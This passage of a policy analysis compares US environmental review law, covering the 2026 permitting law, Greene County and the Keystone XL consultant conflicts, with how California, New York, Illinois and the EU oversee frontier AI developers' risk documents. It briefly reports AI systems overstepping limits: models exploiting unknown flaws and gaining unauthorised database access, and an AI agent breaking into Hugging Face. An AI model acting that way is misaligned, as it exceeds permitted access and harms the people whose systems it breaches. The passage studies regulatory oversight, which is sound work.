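Both sides need a comparison between projects that faced a serious threat of litigation and similar projects that did not, and neither has one. The critics have shown that lawsuits often last for years, but they haven't shown that the longer documents are no better, because nobody has scored a large sample of statements for accuracy. The defenders have a believable account of how review changes projects but no estimate of how often it does.

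### The permitting law of December 2026

Congress changed NEPA without waiting for better evidence. Senators Shelley Moore Capito, Martin Heinrich, Mike Lee and Sheldon Whitehouse, two Republicans and two Democrats, introduced the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on 30 September 2026. The Senate passed it by 62 votes to 33 on 19 November, the House passed it by 249 to 176 on 1 December, and President Trump signed it two days later. Its changes to NEPA took effect immediately. The table combines Joule Post's account of the final law with the late amendments as summarized by Democrats on the Senate's energy (ENR) and environment (EPW) committees.

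| | Before | Under the new law |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit for suing | Up to six years | 150 days |
| Who can sue | People with a concrete injury from the decision | People who allege direct harm and raised the issue in a public comment |
| Where | Usually a district court, then an appeals court | An appeals court, usually the one for the project's region |
| Halting work during the case | A judge could issue a preliminary injunction | Not for a potential NEPA violation alone |
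| If the plaintiff wins | The court could cancel the approval or stop construction | The agency corrects its review while the project proceeds |

The requirement to have commented applies only to projects whose comment period falls after the signing. The D.C. Circuit keeps cases about agency regulations, projects with no physical location, and projects under the federal gas and power statutes.

The shorter deadline may be the least important change, though it has attracted the most attention. Bookbinder, who opposed the bill, conceded in his October memo that 150 days is more than enough for anyone who followed the review. He objected more strongly to limiting plaintiffs to issues they had raised themselves. Normally, a plaintiff may rely on an issue that someone else raised, because the agency has had a chance to respond to it. Under the new rule, a resident who relied on a neighbour to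 comment on the groundwater survey cannot sue over it, even if the neighbour decides not to.

According to Bookbinder's *The Managers' Amendment to the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026), the Senate's November text also lets an agency ignore scientific research published after it announces the review. Supporters of a fixed cut-off can argue that an agency would never finish if it had to revise its study for each new paper. But a cut-off would be much more harmful in a field where the important research is only months old.

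Critics of the law are angriest about its remedy for faulty reviews. In *The permitting bill will let the Trump administration ignore NEPA*, written for the environmental law organisation Earthjustice, Sankar (2026) argues that three provisions work together. First, a court can only send a faulty review back to the agency. Second, the agency may alter or revoke a permit only in limited circumstances, so a corrected review may change nothing. Third, an agency faces penalties for missing deadlines but almost none for shoddy work. The late amendments weaken the second point somewhat, because they also allow an agency to act against a permit on the grounds of harm to human health and the environment.

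Some reformers had shared the worry about remedies. IFP warned in February that a complete ban on cancelling permits would reduce accountability in extreme cases. Its example was a detention centre in Florida's Big Cypress National Preserve, where a judge found in a preliminary ruling that the government had paved 20 acres without any environmental review. Under a rule like the one Congress adopted, a court could order a study of the paving but could not stop it on NEPA grounds. Congress could have chosen a milder option that IFP described, such as letting judges cancel permits only in exceptional cases and otherwise send the review back, or requiring plaintiffs to show that the error had probably changed the decision.

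The Breakthrough Institute's *The NEPA Everyone Is Arguing About Doesn't Exist Anymore* presents the reform as a bargain. The institute wanted Congress to guarantee public comment in exchange for limits on lawsuits. The original National Environmental Policy Act never required a draft environmental impact statement or public comment on one. Those duties came from regulations that the government withdrew in 2025, and the Interior Department has since approved a uranium and vanadium mine after an 11-day review. But the institute acknowledged that agencies hold comment periods partly to defend themselves in court, and that this incentive depends on a real risk of losing. The reform requires comment by statute but removes most of the legal risk an agency would face for ignoring it.

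### The argument applied to AI

Opponents of prior approval for AI models rely heavily on arguments about speed and competition with China. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate committee in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable models. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for the American lead. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that the greatest risk was China achieving global dominance in AI. Supporters of faster permitting also compare the United States with China. At the signing ceremony for a permitting law, Trump said that China had opened 11 nuclear plants in four years and the United States one, according to Inquisitr's *Trump permitting law cuts window to sue over energy projects* (2026).

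Delay does more harm in AI than in mining, because a model may be out of date within a year, whereas ore keeps its value while the Bureau of Land Management studies the groundwater. A review as slow as the median environmental impact statement would outlast several generations of models. Delay can also reduce safety, because people keep using the old model while reviewers examine a safer replacement. Qualified reviewers are also scarce, as supporters of independent review admit. If governments made reviews compulsory, they would have to recruit many reviewers from the teams that now make models safer.

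These arguments apply more to slow review than to review in general. The Dutch environmental commission gives its opinion within about six weeks, and a regulator could study a model during training, leaving little to do before release. The argument about China also depends on how long a review takes and how close the competitor is. Since August 2023, the Chinese government has also required security assessments of many AI services before they open to the public, though officials are largely concerned with political content.

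In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that confining powerful models to a few approved companies creates single points of failure. They would rather make society more resilient, for example by improving the defences of systems that attackers might target. If dangerous models will spread anyway, an official who spends a year reviewing one company's safety case might have done more good by protecting hospitals and power grids. This reasoning is persuasive for cyberattacks, where defenders can use the same tools as attackers, but less so for an engineered disease, which may spread faster than anyone can produce a vaccine.

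### Disclosure and liability instead of approval

One alternative is to let developers release models without permission, but require them to publish what they know about the risks and pay for any harm. California adopted much of the disclosure part in September 2025, when Governor Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed a stricter bill the year before, signed a law requiring large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposes in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that developers be liable for certain harms even if they took reasonable care.

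Holding developers liable for harm after release has advantages over prior review. A harmless model reaches the public without delay. The developer, who knows most about the risk, decides how to reduce it and loses money if it chooses badly. Experts have to examine only the models that cause harm. Standing is not a problem in court, since a victim has an obvious injury, and the published documents help establish what the developer knew. But a developer that expects to see its risk report in court has a reason to write a vague one, so the law would have to specify what the report must contain.

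Liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. If a disaster has a yearly probability p and would cause a loss H, and the company is worth W, the company's expected payment each year is

p × min(H, W).

Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a trillion dollars of damage, and its developer can pay at most the $50 billion it is worth. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but the developer's expected payment is only $5 million. A developer that cared only about money would not spend $6 million a year on a safeguard that removed the entire risk.

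Weil proposes charging for the catastrophe in advance, through punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have been much worse. If a minor accident of the same kind has a yearly probability q, the court would add damages of pH/q. With q at 1 in 100, that comes to $10 billion, which the developer in the example could pay. Its expected payment for the catastrophic risk would then equal the expected damage. But a jury would have to estimate p, which developers and regulators already cannot agree on. The method also fails if the first serious accident is the catastrophe.

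IFP proposed something similar for construction. A company whose environmental review failed in court could keep building if it posted a bond large enough to pay for repairing any damage that the corrected review identified. This could work for a wetland, which the company can restore or replace, but not for a model that thousands of people have already downloaded or for deaths that a model has helped cause. Someone also has to estimate the possible damage to set the size of the bond, so the bond does not remove the need for an assessment.

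Weil would also require developers of dangerous models to carry insurance. The nuclear industry's experience suggests that insurers might not offer enough coverage. In 1957, Congress capped what American nuclear operators could owe for an accident, initially at $560 million, because private insurers would not fully cover a reactor disaster and companies were reluctant to build without protection. An AI insurer would want to examine a model before covering it, and a developer that no insurer accepted could not legally release its model. Compulsory insurance would therefore bring back prior approval, with an insurer making the decision.

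## Which authorities can reject an AI developer's assessment

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require developers of the most advanced AI models to write about the risks. Britain has no comparable statute. None of these laws makes a developer wait for approval before releasing a model, but they differ in what officials can do about a document that is missing, false or weak. A state attorney general can sue the developer for a penalty. The European Commission can also test the model and, as a last resort, make the developer withdraw it.

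The developer in the five-line safety case could file nothing, file a false safety case, or file an honest but unconvincing one. A false one might state that outside experts got no dangerous help from the model when two of them did. An honest but unconvincing one might correctly state that the experts got no such help, but they had only two days with the model, which the developer sincerely believes was enough. Officials need no expertise to notice a missing document, and they can expose a false one if they obtain the test records. To reject the honest one, they have to judge whether the tests were good enough, and they need a law that makes poor tests a violation.

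### What California receives

California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most duties fall on developers whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The law concerns catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

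A large developer has to produce:

- A safety framework, published on its website. It covers ten topics, including the developer's danger thresholds, its safeguards and its internal use of models. The developer must follow the framework and review it every year.
- A transparency report for each new model, no later than the release. It summarises the risk assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators.
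- A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. This goes to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets. The public cannot obtain it under the state's public records law.

SB 53 lets a developer publish its transparency report at the same time as the model, so outsiders may not get the chance to comment on a draft that they would have with an environmental impact statement. The state receives only summaries of the developer's assessments. The law gives neither the Office of Emergency Services nor the Attorney General a specific power to demand the full assessment, test the model, order changes or stop a release. The Attorney General could obtain documents while suing over a suspected violation, and a developer that redacts a published document must keep the removed text for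 five years.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions. SB 53 does allow employees who manage the risk of serious safety incidents to report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger, to the Attorney General, and to sue a developer that retaliates.

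The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that only just qualifies as large.

### How far state law reaches a weak argument

SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. It excuses such a statement only if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. If a developer tested its model for two days and then wrote that the model could not help anyone build a biological weapon, the Attorney General could argue that the statement was unreasonable, even if the developer believed it.

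The Attorney General would also have to show that the statement was false or misleading, which may mean proving what the model can do. A careful developer would write only that its tests found no sign of the model giving dangerous help. That could still mislead readers if the developer left out how short the tests were. If the developer discloses that the experts had two days, the Attorney General would have little basis to sue, even though the argument for safety is just as weak.

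The duty to follow the framework gives the Attorney General another possible claim. A developer that promises outside experts four weeks with each model violates its framework if it gives them two days. The meaning of a promise to do "appropriate" testing is open to argument, so precise promises carry more legal risk than vague ones. The developer writes the framework and may change it, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, but does not require the approach to be adequate.

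These rules reverse the burden of proof in a safety case, because California has to convince a court that the developer broke a rule.

### New York's registration and Illinois's audit

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires nearly the same documents as SB 53 and has the same rule on false statements. Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each topic in their frameworks, which might let the state's attorney general treat a vague framework as a violation. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

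The law also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services. Large developers pay for the office in proportionate shares. It can write rules, including ones that add to what developers must report or publish. It could probably use these rules to ask for fuller evidence than the summaries contain, but the law does not let it test a model.

A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts. This requirement resembles a licence, but the law does not let the office refuse a statement because a model is dangerous. A company that fails to file owes $1,000 a day, on top of its unpaid share of the office's costs.

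Illinois copied the disclosure statement and added an annual independent audit, which Dougherty (2026), reporting for Capitol News Illinois, describes as the first such requirement in the country. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the disclosure statement and whistleblower protections start in January 2027, and the framework and audit duties start a year later.

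Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer hires the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor can see all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, although the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises without taking notes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send one to the state. The developer may still redact the report if officials ask to see it. A private auditor may therefore read evidence that the Attorney General has no express right to see.

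The auditor has to report whether the developer substantially complied with the law's rules on frameworks and reports. Such an audit could repeat the fault that Haddon-Cave found in audits of military safety cases, because an auditor could confirm that the developer held a meeting to review its safeguards without asking whether they work. But the same rules forbid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a thorough auditor would have to compare the developer's public claims with its test records. This should expose false statements and perhaps some unreasonable ones. A critical report triggers no penalty by itself, though the Attorney General could use it as evidence in a lawsuit.

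### The Carnegie study of SB 53

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, examines how California should implement SB 53. It presents the law as a response to the dilemma that regulating too early may lock in rules that don't work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 relies on companies to choose their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies are then supposed to verify what the companies say. The resulting evidence should help legislators write better laws later.

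The study finds that some risks have gone from hypothetical to documented in the year since California passed SB 53. For example, models have exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. The study identifies early choices that will shape the system for years, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. It recommends that California strengthen its capacity for evaluating models, make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. It calls SB 53 a critical first step and says that more should follow.

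SB 53's text provides more for trusting developers than for verifying their claims. Singer and colleagues write that the approach empowers government bodies to verify companies' claims, but the law gives those bodies summaries and the right to sue. The Office of Emergency Services cannot order more detailed frameworks on its own, because the law lets it write rules only about accepting federal incident-reporting standards in place of the state's. To require more detail, the Attorney General would have to win the point in court, or the legislature would have to amend the law. New York's office could probably require it by rule.

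California is at least acquiring expertise, since one of the study's writers now works at the Office of Emergency Services. But another has joined Anthropic and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI, so the state is recruiting from the same small pool of experts as the companies it oversees.

### The European Commission's powers

The EU AI Act requires a company that provides a general-purpose model with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most advanced models, to assess and mitigate that risk no matter what its own framework promises. A developer that does this badly can break the law even if everything it files is true.

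A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to give their safety framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, normally by the time of release. The report must explain in detail why the remaining risks are acceptable and under what conditions that justification would no longer hold. The report is close to a safety case, and the AI Office can read it unredacted. Signatories also agree not to proceed with a model if they judge its risks unacceptable.

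*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta has not signed. A company that does not sign must still comply with the act and show the Commission how it does so.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes its powers as a sequence designed to escalate. If the AI Office doubted the two-day test in the example, it could start by asking for more evidence. The European Commission's *Article 91* allows requests for the developer's documentation and any additional information needed to assess compliance, so officials could ask for the experts' full notes and the reason the tests were so short.

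Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the AI Office can test a model itself. It must first consult a board of member states, and it must either have found the developer's documents insufficient to assess compliance or be investigating a systemic risk (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*). Independent experts may do the testing, and access can extend to source code (European Commission, *Article 92*).

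The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) goes further than the agreements American companies have made with embedded assessors. The Commission can demand the same access the developer's employees have, including to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. It can make the developer switch off any logging that would show what the testers tried. The Commission chooses the experts after considering their contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. The developer may object to an expert but cannot veto the choice.

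If tests of a model raise a "serious and substantiated concern", *Article 93* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request new safeguards from the developer. The Commission can also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model where this is necessary and appropriate. The developer may offer commitments instead, which the Commission can make binding. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses its requests.

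The Commission can request steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54 of the EU AI Act, but this power does not expressly cover Article 55, which contains the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk. The Commission apparently has to evaluate a model itself before it can demand better safeguards, so an unpersuasive report from the developer is not enough. Its power to have a model withdrawn does not carry this condition. The act's preamble, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, favours a broad reading, since it says that officials should be able to enforce the duties through both safeguards and withdrawal.

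The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The Commission can fine only intentional or negligent conduct, so a developer that was honest but careless can still be fined. It must give the developer at least 21 days to reply before imposing a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the amount.

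If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the act, the implementing regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. None of the other three laws comes as close to granting a power to refuse. But a developer may still release its model unless the Commission intervenes in time.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
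|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| Main documents | Public framework; report at release; summaries of internal-use risk, usually every three months | As in California, plus a disclosure statement every two years | As in California, plus an annual disclosure statement and audit | Risk documentation; for signatories of the code, a framework and a report on each model |
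| Demand more evidence | No specific power | By writing new reporting rules | No specific power; the auditor sees more than the state | Yes |
| Test the model | No | No | No | Yes, under conditions |
| Order changes | No | No | No | Yes, normally after an evaluation |
| Block or withdraw a model | No | Not on safety grounds | Not on safety grounds | Yes |
| Maximum penalty for the main violations | $1 million each | $1 million, then $3 million each | $1 million, then $3 million each | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million |
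| Lawsuits by outsiders under the act | Only by employees who suffer retaliation | None | None | No specific right; some can complain to the Commission |
| Missing document | Penalty | Penalty | Penalty | Fine |
| False document | Penalty, unless the statement was honest and reasonable | As in California | As in California | Fine, if intentional or negligent |
| Honest but unconvincing argument | Only if it is misleading and unreasonable, or breaks the developer's framework | As in California | As in California | Yes, if the developer failed to assess or mitigate the risk adequately |

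### Who can complain

A researcher who finds a flaw in a developer's published argument has few formal ways to pursue it. In California, New York and Illinois, the researcher can write to the attorney general, who may ignore the letter. The New York and Illinois laws expressly give private parties no right to sue over violations, and in California only the Attorney General can recover the penalties. All three laws leave other laws in place, so someone injured by a model can still sue for damages.

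The European Union gives companies that build products on someone else's model a formal right to complain. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lets them allege that the model's developer has broken its duties. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 89 Monitoring Actions*, they must give the facts, the provisions at issue and their reasons. If the Commission opens proceedings because of a complaint and then wants to drop them, it must hear the complainant first. These companies know the model well, but they depend on its developer, which may discourage them from complaining.

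Members of the public can't use that channel. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* is open to everyone, but it doesn't cover the duties of general-purpose model developers. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* also mentions an anonymous tool for whistleblowers, but only eligible professionals can use it. The researcher might do better to persuade the act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts that can send the AI Office a formal alert about a systemic risk and ask the Commission to obtain information from a developer.

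### How the Commission uses its powers

The European Commission says the AI Office has received information from developers since August 2025 and has held "technical compliance dialogues" with them about how they assess and mitigate risks. The Commission calls these talks "a first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers if they are not enough. British offshore assessors also rely on discussion, but an AI developer can keep selling its model during the talks.

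Soares reports that researchers and civil-society groups urged the Commission to use the new powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the appeal, expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years. Days before the powers took effect, an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. An association of small technology companies complained of Europe's silence. The Commission is also under political pressure. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law.

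PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* notes that full enforcement reaches models on the market before August 2025 only in August 2027, so these models may escape it for longer than newer ones.

Staffing is likely to limit how many arguments the AI Office can examine closely. A Commission official told Soares that the office had 145 staff, including 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team. Touzet wanted them to concentrate on the few companies that develop the most capable models. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for enforcement, subject to the EU's 2027 budget.

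## Whether it matters who writes and who pays

An agency with too few experts depends on documents that other people write. In 1972 a court ruled that a US agency could not rely on an applicant's own account of a project's effects. Since 2023 a federal statute has let applicants write the whole environmental impact statement. In the decades between, agencies often used consultants whom the applicant paid and the agency directed, an arrangement that an AI regulator could copy.

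### The applicant's statement in *Greene County*

In 1968 the Power Authority of the State of New York, a public body, applied to the Federal Power Commission for a licence to build a hydroelectric plant southwest of Albany. One of the plant's power lines would cut a strip 35 miles long and 150 feet wide, partly through the scenic Durham Valley. The county planning board, a town and a residents' association objected.

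The Commission's rules under NEPA required every applicant for a major project to write its own detailed statement of the project's effects. The Commission's staff also had to write a statement if nobody contested the application, but not if somebody did, so the Commission did less work of its own on the projects that people doubted most. The Power Authority began its statement by declaring that the line would have no significant adverse impact. The Commission checked the statement's form, sent it to other agencies for comment and scheduled a hearing.

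In *Greene County Planning Board v. Federal Power Commission* (1972), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit held that the Commission had "abdicated a significant part of its responsibility". The court wrote that an applicant's statement was likely to rest on "self-serving assumptions" and that objectors seldom have the money or expertise to expose them. The Commission replied that its staff had done field research and would testify about it, but the court wanted a single coherent analysis that opponents could attack. It ordered the staff to write one before the hearing examiner reached an initial decision, and it let the objectors cross-examine witnesses about it. The court refused to make the Commission or the Power Authority pay the objectors' costs.

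Environmental Law Reporter's *Delegation of the Drafting of Environmental Impact Statements* (1972) recounts that the Commission resisted. The Commission considered itself bound for that one power line at most, and went on to issue at least 23 notices under its old rules. It made three arguments that AI regulators could also make today: applicants hold the environmental data, a licensing agency cannot control how many applications it receives, and the Commission had no budget for more staff.

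In December 1976 the same court upheld the Commission's decision to allow the line through the valley, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Greene County Planning Bd. v. Federal Power Comm'n* (1976). The change of author had given the objectors a better document to challenge, but it did not stop the line from being approved.

### Consultants with no stake in the project

The 1978 rules were strictest about who could write the most important document, the full impact statement. With limited exceptions, only a government agency or a consultant chosen by one could write it. The consultant had to declare that it had no financial or other interest in the outcome. An applicant could supply information for any review and could draft a short environmental assessment, as long as the agency evaluated the work. The Council on Environmental Quality wanted agencies to verify an applicant's work,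 but not to redo it if it was acceptable. If an agency used an applicant's data in an impact statement, it had to name the people who had evaluated the data.

How strict the declaration was depended on the meaning of "interest". In 1981 the Council said the word covered any known benefit other than a better professional reputation. Two years later, it decided that some agencies were applying the rule too strictly and narrowed the definition. A firm could not write the statement if it held the contract to build the project or owned the site. The Council doubted that a conflict existed without an arrangement of that kind or a promise of future work, so a consultant that merely hoped for more work from the applicant could sign.

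Courts seldom enforced even the narrower version:

- In *Brandon v. Pierce* (1984), the author of the statement also had a contract to do the engineering if the project went ahead. The judges accepted the statement because the city had supervised the author, although the city was itself the applicant for federal money.
- In the 1991 case about the Toledo airport, the aviation regulator had never obtained the consultant's declaration. The court ordered it to get one and left the statement in force.
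- In a 1998 case about a Colorado road project, the author expected construction work on the project but had no enforceable contract for it. The court did not consider this enough to invalidate the statement.

In the Colorado case, the judges said the main question was whether a breach of the rules had compromised the objectivity of the process. An agency could show that it hadn't by proving that it had kept control of the consultant. The rule on conflicts of interest was therefore only as effective as the agency's supervision, which was weak in the case of the Keystone XL pipeline.

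### Keystone XL

In third-party contracting, the applicant pays the consultant and the agency gives the instructions. The government gets help without spending taxpayers' money, and applicants accept the cost because the agency's own staff would take longer. In 2006 the State Department adopted a version developed by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which had replaced the Federal Power Commission. It worked as follows:

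1. The applicant drafts an invitation to bid, and the agency edits and approves it.
2. The applicant decides which consultancies receive the invitation.
3. The applicant reads the bids, screens them for conflicts of interest and sends the agency its three favourites in order of preference.
4. The agency chooses one of the three.
5. The applicant signs the contract and pays the bills, but the agency directs the work.

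Keystone XL was a proposed 1,700-mile pipeline to carry oil from the tar sands of Alberta to the Gulf Coast. Because it would cross the border, its developer, TransCanada, needed a presidential permit and applied to the State Department for one in September 2008. TransCanada invited nine consultancies to bid to write the impact statement. Four did. TransCanada ranked Cardno Entrix first, and the Department chose it.

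In October 2011, *The New York Times* reported that Cardno Entrix described TransCanada as a "major client" in its marketing. Fourteen members of Congress asked the Department's inspector general to investigate.

The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Special Review of the Keystone XL Pipeline Permit Process* (2012) found no evidence that TransCanada had improperly influenced the Department's choice of contractor, Cardno Entrix. For an earlier pipeline, the Department had picked Entrix even though TransCanada ranked another firm first. Of the money TransCanada had paid Cardno Entrix over about nine years, 99.7 percent was for government reviews of pipelines and 0.3 percent was for two private projects. Because federal agencies had directed nearly all of the work, the inspectors saw no conflict of interest.

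This reasoning leaves out the fact that a consultancy can bid for such work only if the applicant invites it. A firm that offends a large pipeline company therefore risks losing later government reviews as well as private contracts. The inspectors also relied on revenue figures that Cardno Entrix itself had disclosed.

Their findings about the Department were more damaging. Officials had accepted the consultant's conflict-of-interest statement without making their own inquiries, and had never obtained the certificate that TransCanada should have provided. At first, one official and a lawyer supervised the whole impact statement, with some help from a colleague. The NEPA coordinators were diplomats serving limited terms, who had little or no experience with the law when they started. The Department had to consult the US Fish and Wildlife Service about endangered species, but the Service's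 officials initially dealt almost exclusively with Cardno Entrix.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gave the draft its worst rating for quality, and the extra work that followed added 11 months. The inspectors thought a more expert department might have avoided this. The EPA and the Department of Energy also criticised the State Department's reasons for rejecting alternative routes. The final statement listed 14 major alternatives and rejected them all. In November 2011, after further protests, the Department agreed to study routes that avoided the Sand Hills, a sensitive area of Nebraska. The Department's inexperience could explain these faults, even if the consultant was not protecting the route preferred by the company that paid it.

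The inspectors recommended reducing the applicant's role in choosing the consultant, screening for conflicts more carefully and hiring a permanent NEPA specialist. In *Investigation reveals flaws in State Departments Keystone XL review process* (2012), the environmental group Friends of the Earth drew attention to the failings and said the report raised fresh concerns about how the State Department had produced the statement.

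President Barack Obama had refused the permit in January 2012, saying that Congress's deadline left too little time to assess the pipeline. TransCanada applied again in May, and the Department chose a new consultancy, Environmental Resources Management (ERM), under revised rules. This time six officials read the bids and interviewed every bidder. But when the Department published ERM's bid in March 2013, it removed information that ERM considered confidential. More than twenty organisations wrote to complain about ERM's disclosures and its links with companies that stood to gain from the pipeline. Some of ERM's experts had worked for TransCanada.

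The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Keystone XL Pipeline Project Compliance Follow-up Review* (2014) again cleared the Department. ERM had told officials about its experts' earlier work for TransCanada, which they did before joining ERM and which did not concern Keystone XL. The Department's lawyers had looked into this but had not written down their analysis before May 2013, so the inspectors had to reconstruct it largely from interviews. The inspectors concluded that publishing only part of the file had made the Department appear to be hiding a conflict.

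Mother Jones' *State Dept. Investigators* (2014) called the report another blow to the pipeline's opponents, while the construction magazine ENR noted that it had prompted calls to re-examine how the Department selects contractors. Both investigations focused on whether officials had followed the rules. The inspectors did not test the impact statements' predictions, so their reports cannot show whether TransCanada's money affected what the consultants wrote.

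### Letting the applicant write the statement

Congress went much further in 2023. Section 107(f) of NEPA requires lead agencies to create procedures that let a project's sponsor prepare a short assessment or a full impact statement under the agency's supervision. The agency must "independently evaluate" the document and take responsibility for its contents. In Legal Planet's *Having the Fox Guard the Henhouse?* (June 2023), the law professor Dan Farber found it odd that a federal agency must take part in preparing a state government's statement for a federally funded project but can choose whether to help a private company with one.

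The Council on Environmental Quality could have set common conditions for every agency, but it withdrew its regulations in April 2025. That September, its chairman issued a memo, *Implementation of the National Environmental Policy Act* (Scarlett, 2025), which gave agencies an optional template for their own procedures and advised them to put efficiency and certainty above every other policy objective. Each agency now largely decides for itself what a statement's author has to disclose.

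In July 2025 Congress also let sponsors pay for a faster review. Under the U.S. Code's *Project sponsor opt-in fees for environmental reviews*, a sponsor that pays the fee gets a short assessment within 180 days or a full statement within a year, about half the usual limits. The fee is 125 percent of what the government expects the document to cost. If the sponsor writes the document, the fee covers the agency's supervision and any part the agency writes.

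Suppose an impact statement would cost an agency $2 million to write or $200,000 to supervise. The sponsor would pay a fee of $2.5 million if the agency wrote it, or $250,000 plus its own drafting costs if the sponsor wrote it. The fee does not depend on what the agency concludes, so it gives officials no direct reason to approve the project. But the sponsor pays less if the government expects to supervise less, and the shorter deadline leaves less time for supervision. Farber had warned that even under the ordinary two-year limit, agencies would have to make applicants finish their drafts early to leave time for an independent review.

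The Interior Department, which includes the Bureau of Land Management, completed its rule on these documents, *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations*, in February 2026. The rule sets a different standard for each type of author. A consultant that works for the government must declare that it has no financial or other interest in the outcome. An applicant, or a consultant that the applicant directs, has a stronger reason to favour the project but only has to disclose its interest.

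| Source of the rule | Who may write a full statement | What an outside author must declare | What the agency must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Greene County*, 1972 | The agency's staff | Not applicable | Write its own statement before the examiner decides |
| 1978 regulations | The agency, or a consultant it chooses | That it has no interest in the outcome | Guide the work, evaluate it independently and take responsibility |
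| Section 107(f), 2023 | The applicant as well, under the agency's procedures | Left to the agency | Supervise, evaluate independently and take responsibility |
| Interior rule for applicants, 2026 | The applicant, or a consultant it directs | Any interest it has | Verify the methods, record the review and approve the document |

Commenters on the rule warned of bias. The Department replied that Congress had "resolved any concern over potential conflicts of interest" by allowing applicants to write the documents. This is partly right, because no rule could remove a mining company's interest in its own mine. But the Department could still have barred the company from promising its consultant a bonus that depended on the mine's approval.

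The rule also requires the company to hand over all the environmental studies it has prepared for the project and certify that the set is complete. The Bureau must verify the company's methods, and can ask another agency to do so if it lacks the expertise. The Bureau can demand changes or reject the document at any time, and the company may not draft the final decision.

The duty to hand over every study may be the most useful of these. If the company surveyed the groundwater in the dry season and left the results out of its draft, the survey should still reach the Bureau's files, and a judge might later read it in the administrative record. The duty does not help if the company avoided bad news by never doing the survey.

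### Evidence that funding affects findings

There is little direct evidence on whether an impact statement's content depends on who writes it or who pays for it. Until recently, American applicants could not normally write full statements, so researchers had few applicant-written ones to compare. Applicants did write short assessments, but most agencies never counted them.

Research from other countries mostly describes the problem without measuring it. Jones, Garratt and Barker, in *Evaluating Pro-Project Bias in EIA*, quote a common complaint that assessment systems favour the developer, and ask whether the bias exists. *Critical challenges to consultants in pursuing quality* (2015) uses interviews, observation and a review of assessment reports from Cambodia to describe consultants who face political pressure and lack money, time and data. That design cannot separate the funder's effect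 from the effects of these other factors.

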